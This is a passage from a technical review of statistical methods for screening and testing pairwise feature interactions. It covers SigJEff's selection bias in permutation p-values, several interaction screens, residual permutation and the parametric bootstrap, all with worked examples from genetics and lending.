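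In another setting, the first 50 variables formed blocks of ten, with negative correlations between a few randomly chosen pairs in each block. SigJEff was still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

In the remaining setting, the variables were independent, and SigJEff and SAM performed almost identically. This is because the score reduces to $a^2 + b^2$ when $r = 0$, so the greedy partition follows the marginal ranking, pairing the two variables with the largest differences, then the next two, and so on. Qiao and colleagues conclude that little is lost by screening pairs when there are no joint effects beyond the marginal ones. That seems right for the ranking, but an auditor would still be wrong to read the pairs as features that work in combination.

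The simulations with correlation favoured SigJEff because all the real differences had the same sign and the built-in correlations were negative, the combination that raises $m$ most. For two features with equal differences $a$ and correlation $r$, the score is $2a^2/(1+r)$, which is $10a^2$ at $r = -0.8$ and about $1.1a^2$ at $r = 0.8$. Features that measure similar things, such as income and credit limit, tend to be positively correlated and to differ between the classes in the same direction, so the gain over a marginal ranking would probably be small for them.

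Qiao and colleagues list the first 50 variables each method chose on one simulated dataset, which gives a sense of the error rates. SigJEff's list contains 16 of the 50 real variables, and SAM's contains 10. The first five SigJEff pairs together contain exactly variables 1 to 10, including 7 and 9, which are missing from SAM's list. But 34 of SigJEff's 50 variables are noise, and some pairs combine a real variable with an unrelated noise variable, such as 12 with 95.

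With 5,000 variables, SigJEff took an average of 157 to 251 seconds of processor time per run, depending on the setting, while SAM took about 0.2 seconds.

### Choosing pairs before shuffling

The sixth pair on that SigJEff list consists of variables 93 and 425, the two noise variables that SAM ranked highest. Such a result is to be expected, because SigJEff uses the real labels to choose the pairs, and Qiao and colleagues say that they do not repeat the partition on the shuffled data. A pair selected from thousands for its high score is therefore compared with shuffled scores that went through no such selection.

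Qiao and colleagues do not discuss what this does to the p-values, but a rough calculation shows that the effect is large. Among 500 independent features with no real difference between the classes, about one will have a t statistic of at least 3.09 in absolute value by chance, and about two will have at least 2.88. The partition puts the top two together. Since they are nearly uncorrelated, the pair's $T^2$ is about $3.09^2 + 2.88^2 = 17.8$. For a pair chosen in advance, the p-value would be $e^{-8.9}$, or about 0.00014. An auditor who runs 1,000 shuffles would expect only 0.14 of them to reach that score, so the empirical p-value would most likely be exactly zero. The top pair would tend to score even higher in practice, because the search also selects for chance correlations.

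A zero is especially harmful here because it passes any significance threshold. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes will produce about 30 zeros even if no gene has any effect. They recommend the formula $(b+1)/(M+1)$, which would raise the noise pair's p-value from 0 to 0.001, still far too small.

The estimate of the false discovery rate has the same weakness. Qiao and colleagues take the median number of pairs that exceed a cutoff after shuffling the labels, and divide it by the number that exceed it with the real labels. They also multiply by an estimate of the share of pairs without an effect. In the noise example, the top three pairs would have $T^2$ values of about 17.8, 14.6 and 12.9. After a shuffle, only 0.4 of the 250 pairs are expected to exceed 12.9, so the median is zero. The estimated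 false discovery rate is therefore zero, although all three pairs are false discoveries.

Geneticists have measured this effect in similar methods. Mei, Ma and colleagues (2005), in *Extension of multifactor dimensionality reduction for identifying multilocus effects*, searched eight genetic markers unrelated to a simulated disease. When they shuffled the labels but kept the best pair fixed, its p-value was 0.05 with one score and 0.02 with another. When they repeated the search after every shuffle, nearly all p-values were above 0.5.

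Yang, Wan and colleagues (2011), in *The choice of null distributions for detecting gene-gene interactions*, found a larger gap in real data on macular degeneration, an eye disease. They screened 82,143 genetic variants down to 20 and searched those for the best combination, which contained four. Its p-value was 0.0000004 when they treated it as chosen in advance, but 0.148 when they repeated both the screening and the search in each of 500 shuffles. A single variant remained significant, with a p-value of 0.004.

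The effect is sometimes smaller. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same shuffles of Depresjon, a dataset of activity recordings from people with and without depression. Repeating the selection raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from 0.676 to 0.715.

To correct this, the auditor repeats the selection in every shuffle by shuffling the labels, rescoring all pairs and recording the highest score. The same formula then gives the top pair's p-value, with $b$ counting the shuffles whose highest score was at least as large as the top pair's score on the real labels. A $T^2$ of 17.8 among 500 noise features would then have a p-value above one half. The auditor can compare the other pairs on the list with the same highest scores. This comparison is strict, but it limits the chance of reporting even one pair in which neither feature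 is related to the label.

Similar repairs were available before SigJEff. Xiao, Frisina and colleagues (2004), in *Multivariate search for differentially expressed gene combinations*, also selected gene sets with no gene in common, but they reran the whole search on every shuffled dataset. Marron, one of SigJEff's creators, had also worked on a test that retrains a classifier after each shuffle. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional distribution, and a linear classifier still separated them very well. Retraining it after each shuffle produced equally good separation, so the test correctly reported no significant difference.

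Qiao and colleagues avoided repeating the partition because of the computation required, which is substantial with thousands of genes. In an audit of 50 inputs, however, a computer can rescore every pair after each of 1,000 shuffles in seconds.

Testing the chosen pairs on fresh data also removes the bias, but it leaves fewer cases for each step. When Yang and colleagues split their 146 people into three groups for screening, searching and testing, they found nothing significant.

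### The fast version and the brain-tumour data

For very large datasets, Qiao and colleagues also offer a faster way to partition the features. It sorts the features by absolute t statistic and starts with the top 200. It moves the best pair among these to the output list, replaces that pair with the next two features from the sorted list, and repeats. With 5,000 features, this requires about 970,000 pair scores instead of 12.5 million.

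The shortcut assumes that the best pair in any group of features lies among the 200 with the largest t statistics. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that this ties their ranking to the marginal one. They do not spell out that, as a result, two features with weak main effects can form a pair only if the first to enter this set of 200 is still unpaired when the second enters. A feature ranked 2,000th of 5,000 enters after the procedure has removed 900 pairs, and its best partner may already have been matched with another feature. The fast version therefore brings back part of the problem that motivated screening pairs.

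*Covariance-Insured Screening* (2018) instead uses the correlations between features to find those that are "marginally unimportant but jointly informative". *Classification with Ultrahigh-Dimensional Features* (2016) applies the idea to classification. Using correlations fits the formula for $m$, in which a pair can score higher than $a^2 + b^2$ only if its features are correlated.

Qiao and colleagues used the fast version on gene activity in 37 brain tumours, all glioblastomas of one subtype. Eleven had a mutation in the gene IDH1 and 26 did not. Without using the labels, they discarded genes whose activity varied little, which left 4,280 of 11,338. They then tested how well a classifier could predict the mutation from genes chosen by SigJEff and from genes chosen by SAM. The SigJEff genes gave lower errors at every list length.

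The pair they examine most closely is genes 3169 and 2828. Tested alone, gene 3169 had a p-value of 0.003 and gene 2828 had one of 0.828. On a scatter plot of the two genes, the tumours with and without the mutation lay towards opposite corners. This is close to the case with $b = 0$. Gene 2828 probably helps by cancelling variation in gene 3169 that is unrelated to the mutation, and nothing in the plot suggests that the two genes interact.

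It is hard to see how the fast version found this pair. With a p-value of 0.828, gene 2828 would rank around 3,500th or lower out of 4,280, and would enter the search only after about 1,600 pairs had been removed. Gene 3169, which SAM ranked among the top 50, should have been paired long before that. Perhaps Qiao and colleagues searched this dataset more widely than their description suggests.

SigJEff's error rates should also be read with caution. Its estimated false discovery rate was zero at every list length, but Qiao and colleagues warn that this may result from how they estimated it, and the noise example shows how a zero can arise when every pair is false. They consider the classification errors more reliable. These came from ten-fold cross-validation, in which a classifier learns from nine tenths of the tumours and predicts the rest. But they seem to have chosen the genes using all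 37 tumours before cross-validating. Lai, Reinders and colleagues (2006), in *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, explain that this makes the errors too low, because the tumours used for testing have already influenced the choice of genes. The bias would affect SAM as well, but a search over pairs has more opportunities to fit chance patterns. And with only 37 tumours, one more mistake raises the error rate by 2.7 percentage points.

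Lai and colleagues compared gene selection methods on seven cancer datasets, keeping selection and testing strictly separate. On five of the datasets, ranking genes one at a time gave consistently better classifiers than selecting them jointly. A method that built its gene list pair by pair was significantly worse on most of the datasets. They concluded that the datasets had too few samples to detect correlation patterns reliably, even if such patterns existed.

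## Screening for interactions when main effects are weak

SigJEff can find a pair only if the class averages differ on at least one of its features. Many other searches impose a similar restriction on purpose, through the heredity assumption that features which interact also have main effects. Strong heredity requires a main effect from both features, and weak heredity from at least one. (Some methods for explaining language models rely on a related idea, called hierarchy.)

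The heredity assumption greatly reduces the number of pairs to search. With 5,000 features, there are about 12.5 million pairs. If ten of the features have main effects, a search under strong heredity covers 45 pairs, and one under weak heredity covers 49,945.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, recount two classical arguments for heredity. The statistician David Cox argued that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with interactions. Peter McCullagh and John Nelder argued that the zero point of many scales is arbitrary. If the outcome is $x_1x_2$ and someone measures $x_2$ from a different zero point, as $z = x_2 + c$, the same outcome is written as $x_1z - cx_1$, where $x_1$ has its own coefficient.

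The second argument is about the coefficients in a formula, but a marginal ranking depends on average effects. In the product example, recoding $x_2$ as a 0/1 feature $z$ turns the outcome $x_1x_2$ into $2x_1z - x_1$. This formula satisfies weak heredity, but the correlation between $x_1$ and the outcome is still zero, so a marginal ranking drops $x_1$.

### Ranking features by their squares

Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection*, rank the features twice. For main effects they use the correlation with the outcome, and for interactions they use

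$$\mathrm{corr}(X_j^2,\, Y^2),$$

with every feature centred at zero. If $Y = X_1X_2$, the sign of $X_1$ is unrelated to $Y$. But a value of $X_1$ far from zero tends to push $Y$ far from zero in one direction or the other, so the two squares rise together. For independent normal features with variance 1, Fan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_j^2, Y^2) = 2\Big(\beta_j^2 + \sum_k \gamma_{jk}^2\Big),$$

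where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ alone and $\gamma_{jk}$ is the coefficient of its product with feature $k$. The covariance is zero for a noise feature and positive for any feature that interacts. It is also positive for a feature that has only a main effect. Interaction Pursuit keeps the top features and forms all pairs among them, so it needs one score per feature instead of one per pair.

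In one simulation, with 200 cases and 2,000 independent features, the outcome was $2X_{10} + 2X_{15} + 3X_1X_5$ plus noise. Interaction Pursuit kept the top 37 features for interactions, which included both $X_1$ and $X_5$ in 93% of 100 runs. A ranking by correlation with the outcome kept both in 2% of runs, although it could keep up to 74 features.

Interaction Pursuit uses squared values, so the score is undefined for a feature coded as $-1$ or $1$, whose square is always 1. The score is also undefined when the outcome is an evenly split yes-or-no variable. The method therefore can't find the pair in the product example, and it is of little use for a model whose inputs are mostly yes-or-no answers.

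### Scoring every pair

The other screens score pairs directly, so their cost grows with the square of the number of features. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Categorical Data*, extend the correlation coefficient to three variables:

$$R_{jk} = \frac{\big|E[(X_j-\mu_j)(X_k-\mu_k)(Y-\mu_Y)]\big|}{\sigma_j\,\sigma_k\,\sigma_Y} .$$

The numerator is a joint cumulant, so the method is called joint cumulant interaction screening (JCIS). In the product example, the true pair scores 1. Reese and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 200 cases, 1,000 independent normal features and the outcome $X_1X_2 + X_3X_4$, without noise. JCIS ranked both pairs in the top five in every run. iFORM, which assumes heredity, never ranked either pair that high.

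Another simulation by Reese and colleagues is less relevant to pure interactions than it seems. It multiplies two features coded 0 or 1, and the average outcome is 0.5 when $X_1 = 1$ and 0 when $X_1 = 0$. $X_1$ therefore has a main effect, although they say the simulation has none.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *BOLT-SSI*, fit one regression on each pair of features and another that adds their product. Their score, SSI, is the gain in log-likelihood from adding the product. It is the closest of these scores to the definition of an interaction, because the smaller regression already accounts for both main effects if they are linear.

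Fitting two regressions for every pair is too slow with hundreds of thousands of features, so Zhou and colleagues built a faster version, BOLT-SSI. It reduces each feature to two or three levels and stores each level as a string of bits, with one bit per case. To count the cases that have a particular level of one feature and a particular level of another, it combines the two strings with a logical AND and counts the 1s. For example, 00100101 AND 01000110 gives 00000100, which is one case. Zhou and colleagues used BOLT-SSI to screen about 50 billion pairs of genetic variants in 5,123 people.

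Another simulation had 500 cases and 5,000 independent features. Ten features had main effects, and ten pairs of other features interacted. SSI kept 89% of the true interactions in its top 499 pairs. BOLT-SSI kept only 3% in its top 499, but 62% in its top 5,000. Interaction Pursuit kept 3%.

Interaction Pursuit did so badly here because squares are a poor guide to weak interactions. If an interaction accounts for a share $s$ of the outcome's variance, the outcome's correlation with the product of the two features is $\sqrt{s}$. For a feature with a single partner, the correlation between its square and the outcome's square is only about $s$. Each interaction here accounted for about 7% of the variance, so the two correlations were about 0.27 and 0.07. With 5,000 noise features and 500 cases, the highest correlation that arises by chance is typically about 0.17, which is above the value for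 the squares but below the value for the product.

BOLT-SSI loses information when it reduces features to levels. After two variables are split at their medians, measuring a weak correlation between them equally well takes about 2.5 times as many cases. The loss is larger for an interaction, where the method splits both features and the outcome. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the correlation needs only 10% to 21% more cases, but their formula is for a rank correlation computed from the unsplit data.

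### A screen based on ranks

Anzarmou, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2020), in *The Kendall Interaction Filter for Variable Interaction Screening*, look for pairs whose association depends on the outcome class. They measure association with Kendall's $\tau$. Draw two cases at random: $\tau$ is the probability that both features order them the same way, minus the probability that the features order them in opposite ways. The score compares $\tau$ within each class $k$ to $\tau$ in the whole dataset:

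$$w_{jl} = \sum_k \pi_k\,\big|\tau_k(X_j,X_l) - \tau(X_j,X_l)\big| ,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of cases in class $k$. Scoring all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features took about 14 seconds for 200 cases.

Anzarmou and colleagues tested several screens on 200 cases with 500 features and a yes-or-no outcome. Each screen kept about 38 of the 124,750 pairs. The table shows how often each method kept the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ in 100 runs. SODA assumes heredity.

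| Log-odds of the outcome | Kendall filter | JCIS | Interaction Pursuit | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2X_1 + 2X_2 + X_1X_2$ | 100% | 5% | 100% | 66% |
| $X_1 + X_5 + X_1X_2$ | 89% | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| $X_5 + X_{10} + X_1X_2$ | 98% | 98% | 73% | 21% |
| $X_1X_2$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Interaction Pursuit had an advantage in this comparison because Anzarmou and colleagues gave it the log-odds instead of the yes-or-no outcome. JCIS probably failed in the first row because strong main effects push many probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the product can hardly change them. JCIS also depends on the scale of the features. When Anzarmou and colleagues replaced each feature with its exponential, JCIS kept the pair in at most 9% of runs, while the Kendall filter's results did not change.

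The Kendall filter's perfect score in the first row may be partly due to the main effects, because the filter can give additive pairs a high score. Suppose half of all loan applicants own a home and half have a steady job, independently of each other. A lender approves 90% of applicants with both, 50% of those with one and 10% of those with neither. These effects are exactly additive on both the probability and log-odds scales. But an approved applicant who doesn't own a home very likely has a steady job, so the two features are negatively associated among approved applicants, with $\tau = -0.08$. The value is the same among rejected applicants and 0 among all applicants. The pair therefore scores 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a pure interaction that moves the approval rate between 40% and 60%.

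Anzarmou and colleagues state that the score is zero exactly when the association does not depend on the class. The loan example contradicts this, since $\tau$ is the same in both classes and the score is still positive. They did test the filter on a strongly correlated pair unrelated to the outcome, and it never selected that pair. But neither feature in that pair had a main effect, so the test could not reveal the problem.

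### What sure screening promises

All of these screens come with a proof of the sure screening property. If $S$ is the set of true pairs and $\hat S$ is the set that the screen keeps, then

$$P(S \subseteq \hat S) \to 1$$

as the number of cases grows. The property does not limit the number of false pairs, and a screen that kept every pair would satisfy it too. In the first simulation of Interaction Pursuit, the 37 features form 666 pairs, of which one is real, so even a successful run has a false discovery proportion of 99.8%.

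Every proof also assumes that each true pair, or each feature in it, has a score above some minimum, which an auditor can't check. The other main conditions differ:

| Screen | Scores for 1,000 features | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction Pursuit | 1,000 | Few extreme values in the features and the noise; squares that vary; a limited number of true effects |
| JCIS | 499,500 | Standard deviations within fixed limits |
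| BOLT-SSI | 499,500 | Noise independent of the features; errors that meet a symmetry condition |
| Kendall filter | 499,500 | No class too small; not too many features for the number of cases |

Reese and colleagues prove a stronger result for JCIS, that with enough cases it returns exactly the true pairs. The proof requires every other pair to have a true score of zero, which is unrealistic when inputs are correlated. Their own data on polycystic ovary syndrome, from 4,099 women, appear to show this problem. In a preliminary check of chromosomes 11 to 23, about 300,000 pairs of variants from the same chromosome scored higher than any pair from different chromosomes. Reese and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but the most likely one is that variants close together on a chromosome are often strongly correlated.

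### Testing the screened pairs on the same data

After screening, the auditor still has to test the remaining pairs. Testing them on the same data used for screening usually makes the p-values too small, as it does with SigJEff, unless the screening scores and the test statistics are independent under the null hypothesis.

If the screen keeps $m$ pairs, the auditor can test each at a threshold of $\alpha/m$. When the p-value of a pair without an interaction is independent of all the screening scores, passing the screen does not change the probability that the p-value falls below the threshold. The expected number of false findings is then at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$. The correction must count every pair that passed the screen, including those the auditor never reports, but not the pairs that were dropped. If the screen keeps 666 of about two million pairs, the threshold for $\alpha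 = 0.05$ rises from 0.000000025 to 0.000075. The auditor must also choose the screen's cutoff before looking at the test results.

A screen that ignores the outcome qualifies, such as one that drops features that hardly vary. A screen for main effects also qualifies, at least approximately, if the later test is for the product of two features in a linear regression with normal noise. The regression estimates the product's coefficient only from the part of the product that the two features can't predict, and their main effects carry no information about that part. But this screen misses pure interactions, in which neither feature has a main effect.

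Interaction Pursuit's scores nearly qualify without that drawback. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and the features and noise are distributed symmetrically around zero. Reversing all their signs gives an equally likely dataset. The squares, and therefore the screening scores, stay the same, but the coefficient of every product changes sign. The scores and coefficients are therefore uncorrelated, and in large samples they are roughly independent. Curved effects, or interactions elsewhere in the data, can break this symmetry.

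SSI does not qualify because the screen and a later test of the product would measure the same thing, so the correction has to cover every pair the auditor screened.

### uniPairs and LAMPS

uniPairs, a method by Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, uses almost the same score as SSI. For each pair, it regresses the outcome on the two features and their product, and records the p-value of the product. It then sorts the p-values and keeps the pairs that come before the largest gap between consecutive log p-values. If the smallest p-values were $10^{-12}$, $10^{-10}$, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the later gaps were smaller, it would keep the first three pairs. A version of the lasso then chooses among the single features and the remaining products. The basic method does not impose heredity, though a two-stage variant offers it as an option.

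The gap rule needs no tuning, but it does not control false findings. There is always a largest gap, so the rule keeps at least one pair even when the data are pure noise, although the lasso may still drop it. In HIV drug-resistance data with 1,005 samples and 69 mutations, both versions chose four of the 2,346 pairs.

*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) presents LAMPS, a method that selects single features without requiring them to have main effects. LAMPS trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features. A feature's score is the increase in prediction error when LAMPS averages only the models trained without it. LAMPS then samples high-scoring features more often, up to a probability of 0.8, and repeats the process. It selects the features whose final sampling probability is above 0.4.

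In a pure interaction, a feature improves only those models that also contain its partner. If each model starts with 12% of the features, as in one of Liu and Zheng's examples, the partner is missing from 88% of the models that contain the feature. Once both features have a 0.8 probability of being included, the partner is missing from only 20%. The small models must also be able to learn interactions, which rules out plain linear regression. Liu and Zheng extend their guarantee to features that act through interactions only when the inputs are independent, though they report particularly good experimental results with correlated features. An auditor who uses LAMPS still has to work out which of the selected features interact.

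### Screening a model's predictions

An auditor can run most of these screens on the model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. This removes the noise in the outcomes and lets the auditor add cases without recorded outcomes. The gain from removing noise may be small, because the effects of all the other features still make each pair's score less precise. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues with 5,000 features, noise made up only 4 of the outcome's 54 units of variance. Replacing the outcomes with a perfect model's predictions would raise the correlation with a true product from 0.27 to 0.28.

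The result also depends on which output the auditor screens. If a lender approves every applicant whose $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds a threshold, the underlying score is additive but the decisions are not. A screen of the decisions could show an interaction that comes only from the threshold.

Correlation among the inputs can give a high score to a pair that the model does not use. Suppose a model computes exactly $x_1x_2$ from independent normal inputs, and the data also contain $x_3$, which has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ and none with $x_2$. The JCIS score is 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.8 for $x_2$ and $x_3$, although the model never uses $x_3$. The second pair is a proxy pair, and more cases only make its score more precise. SSI would also rank it highly, since the product $x_2x_3$ alone explains 64% of the variance of the predictions.

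Interaction Pursuit has the same difficulty. Fan and colleagues work out the case in which the outcome is $X_1X_2$ plus noise and every pair of features has correlation $\rho$. The covariance between the squared feature and the squared outcome is $2 + 10\rho^2$ for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $4\rho^2(1+2\rho)$ for every other feature. With $\rho = 0.8$, these are 8.4 and 6.7. The true features still come first, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that noise features correlated with a strong interaction can outrank the features of a weaker one. An auditor with a trained model can detect such a noise feature by changing its value while holding the others fixed. If the model doesn't use it, the predictions stay the same.

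## What a permutation test of a pair tests

The null hypothesis of a permutation test depends on which associations the shuffling removes. An auditor usually shuffles the outcomes and leaves the features alone, which removes any association between the outcome and the two features, including their main effects. The test's null hypothesis is therefore that the outcome is unrelated to the pair. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, but it may reflect only one feature's main effect.

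Suppose that 200 loans fall into four equal groups, and that the first feature raises the default rate from 20% to 60% while the second has no effect:

| Defaults | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

A chi-squared statistic measures how far the four default rates lie from the overall rate of 40%. It is 33.3 here but averages about 3 after shuffling, and only one shuffle in several million would reach 33.3. An auditor who runs 1,000 shuffles will almost certainly get the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, even though the pair has no interaction and contains an irrelevant feature.

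In *A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods*, Edwards, Turner and colleagues (2010) measured how often main effects alone produce a significant result with MDR, a popular search method in genetics. MDR sorts the combinations of two variants into high-risk and low-risk ones, picks the pair that best separates sick from healthy people, and tests it by shuffling who is sick. The simulated data contained two variants with main effects and no interaction. MDR and its version for family data gave 591 significant results across all settings, and the number grew with the sample size and the strength of the effects. The paper also describes a study of Alzheimer's disease in which every combination of two or three variants that included the gene APOE was significant. APOE has a strong main effect, and regressions on the same combinations found no interaction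 that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

They then kept the shuffling but changed the statistic. For the pair that MDR selects, they fit a regression with and without the product of the two variants and used the likelihood-ratio statistic to measure the improvement in fit. They repeated the whole search after every shuffle. This gave one significant result in 800 simulated datasets, where a valid test with a threshold of 0.05 would give about 40. The test is probably so strict because the search picks the two variants with main effects in the real data, but in shuffled data it picks a pair that looks good by chance, often with a chance interaction. Without the repeated search, the test had false positive rates of 39% and 46% in data with no effects, because of the same selection problem as in SigJEff.

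### Why shuffling can't keep the main effects

Bůžková, Lumley and Rice (2010), in *Permutation and Parametric Bootstrap Tests for Gene–Gene and Gene–Environment Interactions*, showed that an exact permutation test of an interaction is not usually possible in genetic association studies. Anderson and ter Braak (2003) define a test as exact if its chance of a false rejection equals the chosen significance level.

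The reason is easiest to see with two yes-or-no features. A valid shuffle exchanges outcomes only between people who would be equally likely to be sick under the null hypothesis. If both features have main effects, those people must share the same values of both features. Exchanging their outcomes leaves the number of sick people in each of the four groups unchanged, so any measure of interaction stays the same and the p-value is always 1. Exchanging outcomes among everyone who shares a value of $x_1$ does change the measure, but it also removes the main effect of $x_2$. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* likewise concludes that neither ordinary permutation nor traditional conditional permutation is valid for interactions.

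Bůžková and colleagues also found that shuffling the outcome can be approximately valid in large samples for specific statistics. The statistic needs to have nearly the same distribution in the shuffled data as it would have in data with main effects and no interaction. A natural measure that lacks this property is the raw difference between two differences,

$$D = (\hat p_{11} - \hat p_{01}) - (\hat p_{10} - \hat p_{00}),$$

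where $\hat p_{11}$ is the observed rate among people with both features, and so on. Take the lender from the previous section, who approves 90% of applicants with both a home and a steady job, 50% with one of them and 10% with neither. $D$ averages zero, as it should. But rates near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample than rates near one half, and after shuffling all four rates are near one half. The shuffled values of $D$ are therefore too widely spread, and a test at the 5% level rejects only about 1.7% of the time.

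The test can also reject too often. Suppose each of two independent risk factors affects 10% of borrowers, and the default rate is 5% with neither, 25% with one and 45% with both. Only 1% of borrowers have both factors, so most of the random variation in $D$ comes from this small group. Shuffling gives the group the overall default rate of 9%, and outcomes vary far less at that rate than at 45%. A test at the 5% level then rejects about 25% of the time, although the effects add exactly.

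Dividing $D$ by a standard error recomputed for each dataset largely removes both errors when samples are large. The likelihood-ratio statistic for a single product has the same advantage. If the regression describes the main effects correctly, the statistic follows the same chi-squared distribution in large samples, whether the main effects are strong or absent.

### Permuting residuals

A more direct repair is to shuffle only what the main effects leave unexplained. For a numerical outcome, the auditor fits a regression without the product, takes the residuals $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$, shuffles them and adds them back to the predictions:

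$$y_i^* = \hat y_i + e_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the shuffle. The artificial outcomes $y^*$ contain the fitted main effects and no systematic interaction. The auditor then refits the regression with the product and records its statistic. Bůžková later compared residual permutation with other methods for continuous, count and yes-or-no outcomes, in *Interaction Testing* (2016).

This test isn't exact either. According to O'Reilly's *Permutation Tests*, removing the main effects leaves the residuals correlated, so they aren't exchangeable. With one case in each cell of a two-by-two table, for example, the residuals are always $r, -r, -r, r$, whatever the outcomes were. The dependence weakens as the number of cases grows. According to PRIMER-e's *Methods of permutations*, shuffling raw data instead of residuals usually makes little difference in analysis of variance, though it tends to be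 more conservative in larger samples. The tests described there use a ratio of variances, which already adjusts for random variation.

Permuting residuals is more awkward with yes-or-no outcomes. If a borrower with a predicted default risk of 10% repays, the residual is $-0.1$. Moving that residual to a borrower with a predicted risk of 50% gives an outcome of 0.4, which is neither a default (1) nor a repayment (0).

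In linear regression, the auditor can skip adding the predictions back, because the main effects don't change the test statistic for the product. In a neural network that step is essential, as Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) found in *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*. Their network condenses the variants of each gene into one number, then combines the genes to predict a trait. To test the interactions, they train a second network that can only add up the effects of the genes. They shuffle its residuals, add its predictions back, train the full network on the result and score all pairs again.

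Cui and colleagues simulated traits from the real variants of ten genes, with six of the 45 gene pairs interacting. Shuffling the trait itself, or using the shuffled residuals without the predictions, made most of the non-interacting pairs look significant. This is probably because main effects make up most of the signal. Without them, the network learns quite different summaries of the genes, or no useful ones, and its interaction scores on the shuffled data are far too low. With the predictions added back, the test correctly found most of the non-interacting pairs not significant. In further simulations with no interactions at all, its false positive rate was close to the p-value threshold, roughly 5% at a threshold of 0.05. Those simulations used only linear main effects, the form the second network assumes, so they don't test what happens when that network fits the main effects badly.

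The same test on three cholesterol measures in 424,389 people from the UK Biobank gave 19 candidate interactions at an estimated false discovery rate of 10%. Nine of them replicated in a Finnish dataset of 4,620 people. (A later section covers other null distributions that involve retraining a model.)

### The parametric bootstrap

Bůžková and colleagues proposed the parametric bootstrap as an alternative to permutation, and it suits yes-or-no outcomes well. The auditor fits a logistic regression with main effects only, then creates artificial datasets by drawing a new outcome for each person from their predicted risk. Someone with a predicted risk of 0.3 becomes a case in about 30% of these datasets. In each dataset, the auditor fits the regression with the product term and records the statistic. *Systematic identification of interaction effects between genome- and environment-wide associations*,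 a study of type 2 diabetes, used this method to estimate the false discovery rate among interactions between 18 genetic variants and 5 environmental exposures.

In a large study of breast cancer, the bootstrap and a standard permutation test gave the same p-values, to two decimal places, after correction for multiple testing. Milne, Gaudet and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, looked for interactions between 12 genetic variants and other risk factors, such as number of children. They ran 72 tests on up to 26,349 women with breast cancer and 32,208 without. To correct for the number of tests, they recorded the smallest of the 72 p-values in each of 10,000 artificial datasets generated by the bootstrap. The strongest interaction, between a variant near the gene LSP1 and the number of live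 births, had a p-value of 0.002 before correction and 0.12 after.

Broc, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Gene- and Pathway-environment Interaction analysis approaches*, got different results from the two methods. Their simulations, which they modelled on those of Bůžková and colleagues, had five genes with ten variants each and an environmental exposure. The exposure and five variants in the first gene had main effects, and there were no interactions. Broc and colleagues tested each variant's interaction with the exposure and combined the p-values in several ways. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, while another method uses only the smallest. These are the false positive rates for all five genes together, at a nominal level of 5%:

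| Method | People | Shuffled outcomes | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 200 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Fisher's method | 1,000 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Smallest p-value | 200 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Smallest p-value | 1,000 | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Each rate comes from 500 simulated datasets, so rates between 3% and 7% are compatible with 5%. Shuffling the outcomes made Fisher's method too conservative, whereas it gave MDR too many false positives. When many variants truly interacted with the exposure, the bootstrap also detected slightly more interactions than permutation did. However, the bootstrap produced too many false positives in small samples. For a gene with 50 variants, Fisher's method with the bootstrap had a false positive rate of 14.4% with 200 people and 5.0% with 1,000.

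The choice didn't matter in the breast cancer study for several reasons. Milne and colleagues used likelihood-ratio tests on tens of thousands of women, so each test statistic had nearly the same distribution with or without main effects. They also used the smallest p-value, and the two methods differed little on that measure in the simulations by Broc and colleagues too. Finally, the variants had weak main effects, so shuffling removed very little. Each copy multiplied the odds of breast cancer by between 0.94 and 1.23. In the simulations, the variants with an effect multiplied the odds by at least 2.7.

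Unlike shuffling, the bootstrap depends on the main-effects model being right. Suppose the outcome depends only on the square of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ at 0.8. If both features are normally distributed around zero, $x_1^2$ is correlated with the product $x_1x_2$ at 0.88. A regression that allows only straight-line main effects misses the curve, so the artificial outcomes lack it too, and the real data appear to contain a strong interaction. Permuting residuals from the same regression fails in the same way.

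This can cause problems even when the features are uncorrelated. *Testing for gene environment interaction* (2019) examines regressions that misspecify the shape of an environmental effect. In linear regression, the estimated interaction can still be right on average if the gene and the environment are independent, but the p-value is often wrong. In logistic regression, the estimate itself is generally biased whenever the gene is associated with the outcome. An auditor who uses the bootstrap should therefore allow for curved main effects, at least for features like age.

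### Comparing correlations between classes

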